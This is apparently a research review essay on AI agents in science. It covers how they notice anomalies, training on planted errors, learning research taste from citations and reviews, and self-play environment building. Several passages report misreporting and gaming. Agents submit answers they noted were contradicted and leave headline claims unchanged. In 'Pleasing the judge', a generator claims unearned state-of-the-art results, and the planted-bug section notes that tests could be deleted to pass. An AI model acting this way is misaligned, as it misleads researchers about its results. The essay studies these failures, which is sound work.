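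In the tests so far, the model was warned that there might be something to find, but researchers usually get no such warning. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into simulated research projects and sometimes gave the agent a plausible but false result. The agent passed if it immediately asked to repeat the study, one of three options it had after every result. When Cui showed models the false results on their own and asked whether they were valid, many did about as well as guessing. The share they caught could be even lower during a project.

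The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't support Cui's conclusion that long projects erode the models' judgement. The agents almost never asked to repeat a study with a true result. An agent that repeats 40% of the false results and almost none of the true ones does far better than chance, even though 40% is less than half. The models date from 2025. It also isn't clear that a neuroscientist would have doubted results designed to look plausible.

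Zhang and Li (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* because they changed the data in ways that made the right response clear. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells and made two altered versions of the data for each, one without the evidence for the answer and one in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data.

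When the evidence was missing, the agents said so in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. One agent noted that the gene PECAM1 wasn't in the dataset but still chose it as "the only option left". This was partly because the agents couldn't choose "insufficient data" as an answer. When Zhang and Li added that option, the agents gave the original answer less than half as often.

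That option didn't help when the evidence was reversed. The agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%, mostly without mentioning a conflict. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest score on TasteVal, followed the new evidence in 59% of runs, so a model that is good at choosing experiments evidently won't always take an unexpected result seriously.

Agents with more freedom have similar problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 100 research tasks, found a lack of scepticism in 39.4% of the agents' analyses. It also found that agents often judged a flawed result correctly in one section of a report but left the headline claim unchanged. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), researchers inspected 64 submissions from agents working on open scientific problems. Some agents recognised that they hadn't met a requirement and documented the shortfall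 without trying to fix it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested similarly answered criticism by adding caveats.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that was working out a molecule's structure from measurements. Its proposed structure should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy but still submitted the structure as its final answer.

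Agents may also be more critical of other people's claims than of their own. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers put a false statement about electrons into an agent's instructions. The agent checked it against the data and rejected it, but then defended its choice of measurement with three claims that its own tables contradicted. This was one of 20 runs, so it illustrates the behavior but doesn't show how common it is.

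Agents have also noticed problems that nobody had asked them about. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), one agent reported that two files in a benchmark were identical, and others reported that the program meant to check their answers was unfinished and crashed. The identical files would have been easy to overlook, unlike the crash. These cases show that agents sometimes notice problems unprompted, but not how often, because there is no count of the faults they missed.

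### Why models pass over oddities

Kuhn argued that noticing an anomaly depends on having expectations, and this applies to models too. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged a paper that gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs, when the real figure was about 0.3 million. The checker couldn't search the web, so it must have learned the size in training.

Models notice fewer errors in fields they know less about. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 58% of the citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine learning papers but only 18% of those in astrophysics papers. Part of the gap arose because more of the machine learning errors could be caught with general knowledge of the field. Skepthical, which has to open each cited paper, found 53% of the machine learning errors and 47% of the astrophysics errors. When it didn't already know what a source said,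 it could look it up and check the citation against it.

When a model runs an experiment, its expectation also has to include how much results vary by chance, because otherwise the model can't tell an anomaly from noise. Fable 5.1 rarely measured this variation on TasteVal.

Training may also teach models to ignore what they weren't asked about. In a typical task with a verifiable reward, the data are sound and the score depends only on the final answer, so a model gains nothing by spending time questioning the data. If the data are faulty but the answer key hasn't changed, questioning them can lower the score. When Zhang and Li graded their reversed data with the original key, runs that followed the evidence scored below runs that ignored it nearly nine times in ten. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise argues that an agent pursuing a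 single objective will probably discard anomalous results.

Instructions make a large difference, which fits this explanation. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a one-sentence request to referee each astrophysics paper. It only read the paper and replied, and found 29% of the errors. When given detailed instructions to check the mathematics, numbers and citations, the same model with the same tools wrote 21 programs to test the papers' claims and found 61%. The model already had much of the ability but didn't use it unless told to. But nobody has compared models trained with and without sound data, so the role of training remains a guess.

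### Mistake or discovery?

Strong expectations help a model notice an oddity but can make it harder to identify the cause. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions that depended on particular genes. The Claude agents then followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They had been able to analyse the data all along, but when they saw the real gene names, their knowledge of biology had probably overridden what the data showed.

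Keeping the old answer may not have been a mistake. If a well-known marker of one cell type appears in another, a biologist should suspect swapped labels before doubting the textbook, and here someone really had tampered with the data. The agents' clearer failure was that most of those that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Reasonable distrust of the data also can't explain every case, because agents changed their answer only 67% of the time when the reversal was biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tests for the same effect in simulated worlds with altered physical laws, but treats the role of prior knowledge as a hypothesis.

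An odd result usually comes from a mistake. Suppose that out of 1,000 experiments, 50 have a fault, one has found a new effect, and all 51 give the same odd reading. The chance that an odd reading is a discovery is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A check that exposes 90% of the faults leaves five, which raises the chance to 1 in 6. A second, independent check of the same quality leaves half a fault on average, so a discovery is now twice as likely as a fault. Penzias and Wilson spent their year on checks of this kind. An agent that attributes every odd reading to the first plausible fault will usually be right, but it will miss any new effect.

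One way to encourage checks for results that do not fit is to assign them to a dedicated agent, which removes the conflict between finishing the task and questioning the result. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes an automated laboratory for lithium compounds with an agent that only looks for abnormal samples, such as ones that conduct ions much better or worse than similar materials. In a second call, a language model proposes a cause, which a follow-up experiment can test.

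None of these studies measures how well a model tells mistakes from discoveries. Such a test would have to include both planted faults and real but surprising effects, and let the model run further checks before deciding which is which.

### Training on planted errors

Planting errors could turn at least part of this ability into a task with a verifiable reward. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a piece of reasoning that is known to be sound, such as "the mean of 4, 6 and 11 is 21 divided by 3, which is 7".
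2. Have a language model describe a plausible mistake, such as dividing by the wrong number.
3. Have it rewrite the reasoning with that mistake, so that 21 divided by 2 gives 10.5.
4. Check that the new version really is wrong and that nothing else has changed.
5. Show it to the model in training, and reward the model for pointing to the division.

The training data also need sound examples and a penalty for false alarms. Otherwise the model can earn the full reward by flagging everything. The proportion of sound examples matters too. Suppose an oddity is 20 times as common in faulty reasoning as in sound reasoning. If half of the training examples are faulty, the model should assign a 95% probability of error to an example with this oddity. If 1 in 100 is faulty, as in the earlier example, it should assign only 17%. A model that has learned to assign 95% will raise too many alarms in real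 use.

Planted errors are easy to produce in large numbers. To test models, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used GPT-5 to create 9,154 errors in 623 papers and Gemini 2.5 Pro to create another 4,025. They aimed each error at one of the paper's main claims. In early trials, the models sometimes inserted only superficial or stylistic errors, and some occasionally refused to write false science.

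Little published evidence shows that training on such errors works, and the most direct result is negative. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models on step-by-step solutions, 20% of which contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a step that recognised the error and another that corrected it. The researchers based these errors on mistakes that similar models tended to make, but the trained models still didn't learn to correct themselves. This doesn't rule out gains in finding errors in a finished paper, which is an easier task than correcting one's own reasoning midway.

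Training on human reviews doesn't seem to be enough to make a model good at finding errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 2% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted. Its small size may be the main reason, but much of the text in reviews is also about things other than specific errors.

It is also uncertain whether any gains would carry over to natural errors. Baumgärtner and Gurevych added 543 planted mismatches to their 92 real ones, and models that found more of the planted mismatches also found more of the real ones, with a correlation of 0.94. Planted errors are therefore a good way to rank models, but the correlation doesn't show that practising on them would help with real ones, which were harder to find. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted mismatches, which it had written itself, while no model found more than 46.7%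 of the real ones.

The planted and real mismatches also differ in content. In 78% of the planted mismatches, the code did something different from what the paper described, compared with 55% of the real ones. More of the real mismatches were omissions, and models are worst at finding important steps that a paper leaves out. Training data could include more deletions, as Litvak's test did after the first round of errors proved too easy. But nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers, because only errors that someone has noticed can be counted.

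## Can models learn taste from citations, reviews and expert preferences?

Models can learn to predict which papers a field will cite and how prestigious a journal each paper will appear in. With training, even small models match or beat much larger ones that weren't trained for this task. It is less clear whether such predictions can teach a model to have better ideas, because researchers had other language models judge most of the resulting ideas and didn't carry them out.

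### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They collect signs of what researchers value and train a model called Scientific Judge to predict them. They then use its predictions as the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas.

They used citations as the signs. Papers in different fields and years gather citations at different rates, so they paired papers from the same narrow subject category and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the two counts differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, a pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but a pair with 100 and 80 would not. They got 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024, and 83% of the pairs were in physics.

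The judge reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and picks the paper it predicts has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one pair, it correctly picked a reinforcement learning algorithm over a method for generating training data, reasoning that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer than ways of producing data. Citations provide hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, compared with 92 in TASTE.

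For the main test, Tong and colleagues used 1,000 new pairs with larger gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score 0%. The smallest model they trained started at 5.3% because its choices depended heavily on the order, so part of its rise to 61.9% must have come from learning to ignore the order.

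The best judge started as Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, in a version with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Test of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
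| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without any special training. The difference of about one point between it and the judge could easily be chance, so the judge is roughly as good as this much larger model. The judge was ahead in physics, which supplied most of its training pairs, and behind in computer science.

The 2025 result is important because some of those papers appeared after the base model's release, so the model could not have read them or learned how often other papers cited them. On the 194 pairs from September to December 2025, training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%.

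Less of the skill carried over to other fields. A judge trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, while the one trained on every field reached 81.2%. But the first judge had about a tenth as many training pairs, which may explain some of the difference.

The ICLR result comes from unusually easy pairs. Tong and colleagues paired papers from the top tenth of scores with papers from the bottom tenth, and the median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. Someone choosing between two reasonable projects faces a much closer decision.

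### Value, fashion and fame

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive, so by this measure a model that predicts citations well has good judgement. But people also cite papers because the topic is popular or the authors are well known. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that citations also depend on the journal's prestige, and that nobody has them when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing.

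Suppose citations depend equally on a paper's value and on how fashionable its topic is, and that these two factors are unrelated and each follow a bell curve. Even a perfect predictor of citations would then pick the more valuable of two papers only 75% of the time. Nobody knows how much each factor really contributes, so 82.7% accuracy at predicting citations can't be converted into an accuracy at judging value.

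The judge isn't given the authors' names, but it might still recognise a famous laboratory from the abstract, for example from an experiment that few could afford. Tong and colleagues therefore built 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer science professor as an author and came from the same quarter and subject category. They built another 245 pairs of papers on similar topics, using a program that measures how close two texts are in meaning. On both sets, training raised the scores of their two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the gains can't come entirely from recognising prominent laboratories or broad topics.

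These controls leave several possibilities open:

- One of a professor's papers may have a more famous co-author than the other.
- Two papers can be close in meaning while only one is about that year's most popular algorithm.
- Both controls still use the abstracts of finished papers, which include results that nobody has when choosing a project.

The last possibility me­ans that the judge may partly be recognising good results instead of good ideas.

 

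*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) raises this objection against Tong and colleagues. It adds that the two papers in a pair usually pursue different goals, so a judge can succeed by recognising popular topics or confident descriptions of results.

The result for online attention is ambiguous for a similar reason. Tong and colleagues take it as a sign that the judge learned something general about scientific value, but a judge that had learned only what is popular would also do well on this test.

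Citations also miss ideas that a field recognises late. Alpher and Herman's late-1940s prediction of radiation left over from the Big Bang is a likely example, since its importance became clear only after 1965. A model trained on citation counts from the 1950s would probably have learned to rank such work too low.

### Learning from journal decisions

Gong and colleagues used a different record of what a field values, the journal in which each article appeared. With the help of experts, they sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch with its research question and theory, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. They then trained small models to predict the tier from the pitch.

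This removes most of the information that a researcher wouldn't have at the start, though authors often polish their theory after seeing their results. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

In management, Gong and colleagues also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members, along with 11 leading models that had no special training.

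| Method, on 120 management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of the experts, on the 89 pitches without a tie | 41.6% |
| Four models trained directly on the tiers | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The untrained models were better at judging pitches than these figures suggest. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time. Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on this task from 76.0% to 84.3%. Much of the large gap in the table therefore comes from placing the boundaries between tiers, and less from telling better ideas from worse ones.

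The experts had the same difficulty. They agreed moderately well on how to rank the pitches but hardly at all on the exact tiers. They also had no labelled examples to practise on, whereas the models trained on 4,479. The study shows that trained models predict journal tiers better than editors do, but not that they have better taste.

Some of the models may have learned the style of particular journals. Gong and colleagues argue against this by noting that the same models scored near chance before training, but an untrained model wouldn't know which stylistic cues went with which tier. In a more informative test, they cut each pitch to a brief statement of the idea. GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model had apparently learned something about the ideas, while the smaller one depended heavily on the longer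 text.

Surprisingly, reasoning made the result worse. Gong and colleagues argue that this kind of judgement is tacit, as Polanyi described, so models learn it better from examples than by spelling out reasons. But they tried only one reinforcement learning set-up, and Tong and colleagues' judges improved a great deal while reasoning before every answer.

Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and for a field's dominant approach. Standards also change over time. When tested on recent articles, a model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% and put too many in the top tier. The same model trained on newer decisions scored 58.3%. Gong and colleagues suggest using such models to sort submissions and having people review the uncertain cases.

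### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations and journal tiers average over many people, who may want different things. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five raters, two PhD researchers and three language models. All five had rated the same 2,000 ideas, which other models had written in response to 400 real research requests.

The table shows how often a reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as a given rater. Guessing would give 50%.

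| Rater to predict | Trained on PhD researcher 1 | Trained on PhD researcher 2 | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.1% | 60.3% | 91.3% |

The two researchers' tastes were similar enough that each one's reward model predicted the other's ratings fairly well. Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's very well but were nearly useless for predicting either researcher's. Two people are a tiny sample, and the task may explain part of the difference, since the models rated six separate qualities while the people gave one overall rating. Still, when several language models are used as a panel of judges, they may agree because they share a taste that researchers don't have.

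Rating 2,000 ideas is a lot of work for one researcher. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from a general model of taste and adjusted it to each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms, using only 15 comparisons from each.

They built the general model with an unusual method for dealing with the delay before a project's value becomes clear. A "student" model judges a proposal using only information available when it was written. A "teacher" model, which also has information about what happened later, identifies the student's errors and rewrites its instructions without revealing the outcome. For example, if the student rated a proposal as novel only because the proposal claimed to be, the teacher might add an instruction to require evidence from earlier papers. The student then uses the revised instructions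 on new proposals. However, language models decided which proposals had turned out better, so the student learned from those models' judgments of the outcomes.

The adjusted models scored 0.693 out of 1 on new comparisons, with more weight given to comparisons where the researcher was confident. The general model had scored 0.680. There were 70 comparisons in total, so the gain from personal feedback is about the size of a single comparison. Two of the researchers made opposite choices about the same pairs, so there were real differences between people, but 15 comparisons captured little of them. When Fan and colleagues started from Tong and colleagues' citation judge instead, the score was 0.644.

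### Turning a judge into a generator

Predicting which ideas people will like is useful for sorting ideas, but a model needs those predictions as a reward to learn to produce better ones. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several alternative follow-up projects, each with a title and abstract. The judge then compares every pair of them.

Suppose there are four ideas, which makes six comparisons. An idea's reward is the share of its three comparisons that it wins.

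| Idea | Wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373, so idea A's advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.373, or about 1.34. Tong and colleagues used groups of eight ideas, which required 28 comparisons per paper.

A tournament compares ideas in pairs, which is easier than scoring each one out of ten. But it has no absolute standard. The average reward is always 0.5, so the best of eight poor ideas gets the same reward as the best of eight brilliant ones.

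According to one of the papers, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may not take a model far beyond what it could already do. In response, Scientific Thinker proposed a bonus for attempts that depart from the model's usual reasoning but still look promising. This is sensible, but whether it works has to be settled by experiment.

Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on pairs of ideas, one from the generator before training and one from after. The trained 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than those in training. But the generator also won 73.0% of the time when its reward came from a judge model that hadn't been trained on citations. Since a generator that hadn't improved would win 50% of the time, about three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on the citation data.

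Kale and colleagues tried to make the reward and the test more demanding. They took about 100,000 computer science papers, extracted a research goal and an idea from each, and sorted them into five classes by citations per year. They trained a reward model on half of the papers and a generator on the other half, so that the generator couldn't benefit from papers the reward model had memorised. The reward model predicted the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and 20% for guessing. Some of its accuracy could come from recognising popular subfields, since they didn't adjust for differences between subfields.

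In the test, the generator received goals from papers it hadn't trained on, and three OpenAI models judged whether each idea it proposed was impactful relative to the published one. By majority vote, 30.7% of the ideas passed before training and 51.7% after reinforcement learning. Training the generator only to imitate published ideas lowered the figure to 26.6%.

Reinforcement learning helped by all three models' ratings, but 19.9% of the final ideas passed with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 81.8% with GPT-4.1, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Kale and colleagues also report scores that give more weight to success against highly cited papers, but these scores are lower than their formula allows given the number of ideas that passed, which makes them hard to interpret.

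### Rubrics drawn from papers

Papers can also supply grading criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) extracted a goal and a list of criteria from each of many papers. A model wrote research plans for the goals and graded its own plans against the criteria, and the grades served as its training reward. In 225 hours of review, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plan to the initial model's for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the criteria. This is the best evidence so far that people, and not only other models, see an improvement.

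The method fails if the question gives away the criteria. Suppose the goal is to measure the noise of the Holmdel antenna, and one criterion is that the plan compares the antenna with a source of known temperature. If the question mentions a reference cooled with liquid helium, a model can earn the point by repeating it. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) therefore takes the question from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments. This reduced such leaks to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in earlier datasets. Models trained on *PaperGym* tasks won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, compared with 28.2% for models trained the same way on an earlier dataset, RubricHub Science.

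These rubrics give a model credit for planning the work reported in the paper, so a different plan that would have worked equally well may lose points. They also start from a goal that somebody else chose, so they can train experimental taste but not strategic taste.

### Pleasing the judge

Every generator here learned from a reward that only approximates what researchers want, and training can exploit the difference. In one example from Kale and colleagues, the goal was to help face recognition systems detect photographs and masks. After reinforcement learning, the generator described a detailed design and added that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built it. The evaluation counted this idea as impactful. The model's training data came from published papers, where successful methods often come with such claims. Scientific Thinker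 also writes its ideas as abstracts, so it could learn to make the same kind of claim.

Gu and colleagues took precautions against this problem. A separate model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it. Another model deducted points for faults such as presenting expected results as established ones. They then removed these precautions one at a time from a generator trained to suit GPT-5.6 Terra, one of their three model raters, and asked Terra to compare the ideas.

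Trained without the deductions, the generator lost 69 of 76 comparisons with the full version. Although this version was trained to satisfy a model of Terra's taste, Terra itself rejected most of its results. Trained with the deductions but no taste reward, the generator lost 51 of 76. The deductions, which are general checks on quality, therefore seem to have contributed more than the learned taste.

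The two PhD researchers each compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. One preferred their own generator's idea in 19 of 30 cases, the other in 17 of 30. The combined result, 36 of 60, is a good sign for an 8-billion-parameter model but could be due to chance.

The votes on Scientific Thinker are open to more doubt. During training, the judge had predicted which paper would have more citations, and the three voting models answered almost exactly the same question. Tong and colleagues found that the same vote was right 84.4% of the time on real papers, but a generator that trains against a judge may produce ideas unlike any real paper. If language models share preferences that researchers don't have, as Gu and colleagues' ratings suggest, a generator could win most of the votes without having better ideas.

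Carrying out the ideas would be the best test. If the trained generator's ideas still won 81.5% of comparisons as finished projects, 20 pairs of projects would have about an 85% chance of showing a statistically significant advantage. At 100 hours per project, this would take 4,000 hours, about as much as Si and colleagues' participants spent carrying out human and AI ideas. If the generator's ideas won only 60% of comparisons, the test would need nearly 200 pairs. It would be wise to plan for the larger study, because the advantage of Si and colleagues' AI ideas disappeared once people carried them out.

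## How does a model build its own training environments?

In self-play training, a language model invents tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. A verifier checks the answers, and the model learns in both roles from the results. This has raised scores in mathematics, programming and the use of apps without human-written training problems, though much of the gain can come early in training. Some models now also write the environments that produce the tasks.

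The idea is older than language models. PowerPlay, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2011, searched for a simple task that the current solver couldn't do, and changed the solver until it could do that task and all the earlier ones. POET, which Rui Wang, Jeff Clune and two colleagues introduced in 2019, generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers and kept the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard.

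### One round of self-play

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in both roles, with the programming language Python as the verifier. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. Take a program that squares the even numbers in a list and adds up the results. A round of training then looks like this:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one, such as this program with the input 1, 2, 4.
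2. Python runs the program twice. If it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs, the task is invalid. Otherwise the output, 20, becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver sees the program and the input and has to work out the output without running anything. It makes several attempts, and each one earns 1 if it reaches 20 and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The share of successful attempts, or solve rate, determines the proposer's reward.
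5. Training adjusts the model in both roles, and the task becomes a possible example for later rounds.

In one of the other two kinds of task, the solver sees the program and an output and has to find an input that produces that output. In the other, the solver sees some inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small model from Alibaba, and its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its practice was in code.

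The model began self-play with abilities it had learned from human text. Self-play raised the mathematics score of its general version from 27.5 to 38.4, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scores 37.0. Self-play therefore did about as well as conventional training. That is impressive given that it used no human-written problems, but it isn't evidence of a new level of ability.

### How hard should a task be?

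If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of *n* attempts succeed or all fail, which leaves the solver nothing to learn from, is

chance of no signal = *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is 0.8% for a task that the solver gets right half of the time, 10% at a solve rate of 25%, and 92% at a solve rate of 1%. More attempts help, but at a 1% solve rate the solver needs about 230 for a 90% chance of at least one success. Tasks that are too easy waste attempts in the same way.

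The proposer's reward should therefore be low at both extremes. In Absolute Zero it is one minus the solve rate, except that it is zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that is highest at 50%:

R-Zero reward = 1 − 2 × |solve rate − 0.5|

With 2 successes in 8 attempts, the solve rate is 0.25. Absolute Zero gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and R-Zero gives 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 before deducting for repetitive questions.

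| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

On average, Absolute Zero rewards the proposer most for tasks that the solver gets right about 26% of the time, compared with half the time for the other formula. The reward rises as the solver succeeds less often, but the proposer gets nothing if all eight attempts fail, which often happens with very hard tasks. Averaged over many groups of eight attempts, the reward for a task with true solve rate *p* is 1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)⁸.

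It isn't clear which formula is better. Huang and colleagues trained the same base models with both methods, and R-Zero scored higher in mathematics, by 3.5 points on a 4-billion-parameter model and 1 point on an 8-billion one. But R-Zero trains models on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero trains them on code, so the comparison is weak evidence about the formulas.

### Long tasks in a fixed environment

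In Absolute Zero, the model invents new tasks, but the environment, Python, stays the same. This approach is harder to use for tasks that take many steps, such as organising an event with several apps. The model proposing a task can't determine at the start what is possible, and the model solving it gets no reward for completing most of it.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli et al., 2026) deals with both problems by having the proposer do the task itself. The proposer first explores the environment, then announces a task and carries it out. Each time it marks a subtask as complete, the training program saves the state of the environment. The solver later starts from the same initial state with only the task description, and the program compares the solver's changes with those in the saved states. Since the proposer has already reached the final state, the task must be possible.

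Suppose a task has three subtasks: create a playlist, add a song and share the list with a friend. Four attempts complete 0, 1, 1 and 2 subtasks, so all four fail. An all-or-nothing reward would give each attempt 0, and the solver would learn nothing. With partial credit, the rewards are 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so training can reinforce the attempt that completed the most subtasks.

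On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.67% of the test tasks. The best earlier self-play method reached about 52%, and training on human-written tasks reached 62.65%. AppWorld's data took its creators five months to produce, so it is useful in practice that self-play came within three points without it. Training on human-written tasks after self-play gave better results than training on those tasks alone.

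The method suits tasks with a single right outcome. If the proposer books one restaurant and the solver books another that fits the description equally well, the solver fails because the states differ.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

Existing software can also supply tasks. In *Toward training superintelligent software agents through self-play SWE-RL* (Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, 2025), one model plants bugs in software and repairs them. As with errors planted in scientific reasoning, whoever makes the change knows the correct original.

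Suppose a function calculates averages by dividing the sum of a list by its length, and a test expects the average of 2, 4 and 6 to be 4. As the proposer, the model changes the function to divide by the length minus one. The function now returns 6 and the test fails, which confirms that the bug has an effect. As the solver, the model has to change the code until all the tests pass again.

If the solver can edit the tests, deleting the failing one is easier than repairing the function, so the final check should use an untouched copy of the tests. The tests also limit what the model can learn, because they can show that the software works as it did before but not whether it should have worked that way.

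### Adjusting an environment after failures

A model can also change the environment that its tasks come from. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which several agents have to cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. A program generates these puzzles from 24 settings, three for each of eight grid sizes: the share of puzzles that have that size, the density of holes, and how often an agent has to wait for another.

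After each round of training, the model receives its failure rate on each grid size and the types of failure. It then chooses the settings for the next 4,000 puzzles. All the training puzzles had two agents, but the tests had three to five.

| Who chose the settings | Valid solutions with three agents |
|---|---|
| No training | 14.8% |
| Nobody (one random choice, kept throughout) | 40.4% |
| The model as it was before training | 45.2% |
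| The model in its current state | 51.7% |

The trained model divided its puzzles among grid sizes more sensibly than the untrained one. The untrained model at first allocated its whole budget to the four smallest sizes. The trained model used all eight but gave the largest only 5% of the puzzles, because it failed at that size too often to learn much.

These results depended heavily on what the model was told. When Chen and colleagues added details of the training algorithm, the share of valid solutions fell to 38.8%, slightly below the random choice. Letting the model read its own summary of an earlier decision also hurt, because it stuck to its old plan despite new evidence. The researchers tried six versions of the instructions and picked the one that scored best on the same benchmarks they report, which probably inflates the 51.7% slightly.

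The experiment shows that a small model can learn something useful from a record of its own failures. However, the model can only change numbers, and people wrote the generator, the rules and the scoring.

### Writing the environment itself

In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the model write those parts too. Their method, EvoEnv, starts from ten example environments. Each environment is a Python program that samples problems, computes reference answers, turns the problems into text and scores the solver's responses.

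In one kind of environment, the solver has to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. A program might pick 8 and 13, which makes the target 21, and add 3, 4 and 10 as distractors. The solver sees only the shuffled list and the target. The scoring code adds up the solver's numbers and checks that they were all on the list. It therefore also accepts 3, 8 and 10, which a comparison with the stored answer would reject. A different random seed gives a different puzzle, so one program supplies as many as training needs.

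A model can build useful training environments for itself because some problems are much harder to solve than to check, which is called solve-verify asymmetry. For example, there are about a trillion ways to select numbers from a list of 40, but checking whether a selection reaches a target sum only requires adding it up. Shi and colleagues describe a second kind of asymmetry, where the model can write a program that finds the answer but can't reliably do the same steps in words, such as when sorting a long list.

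The second kind is less durable than they suggest, because it exists only while the solver can't run code. A model with Python could write the same sorting program and get every answer right. Number puzzles of the first kind would stay difficult for longer, because only the environment's author starts from the solution.

A new environment has to pass several checks before the solver trains on it:

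- Automatic tests confirm that the program runs, gives the same result for the same seed, varies between seeds, and accepts the reference answer but not damaged versions of it.
- The model reviews the code three times, and a single objection is enough for rejection.
- The solver tries eight sample problems once each, and must get at least one right and at least one wrong.
- The text and code can't be too similar to those of earlier environments.

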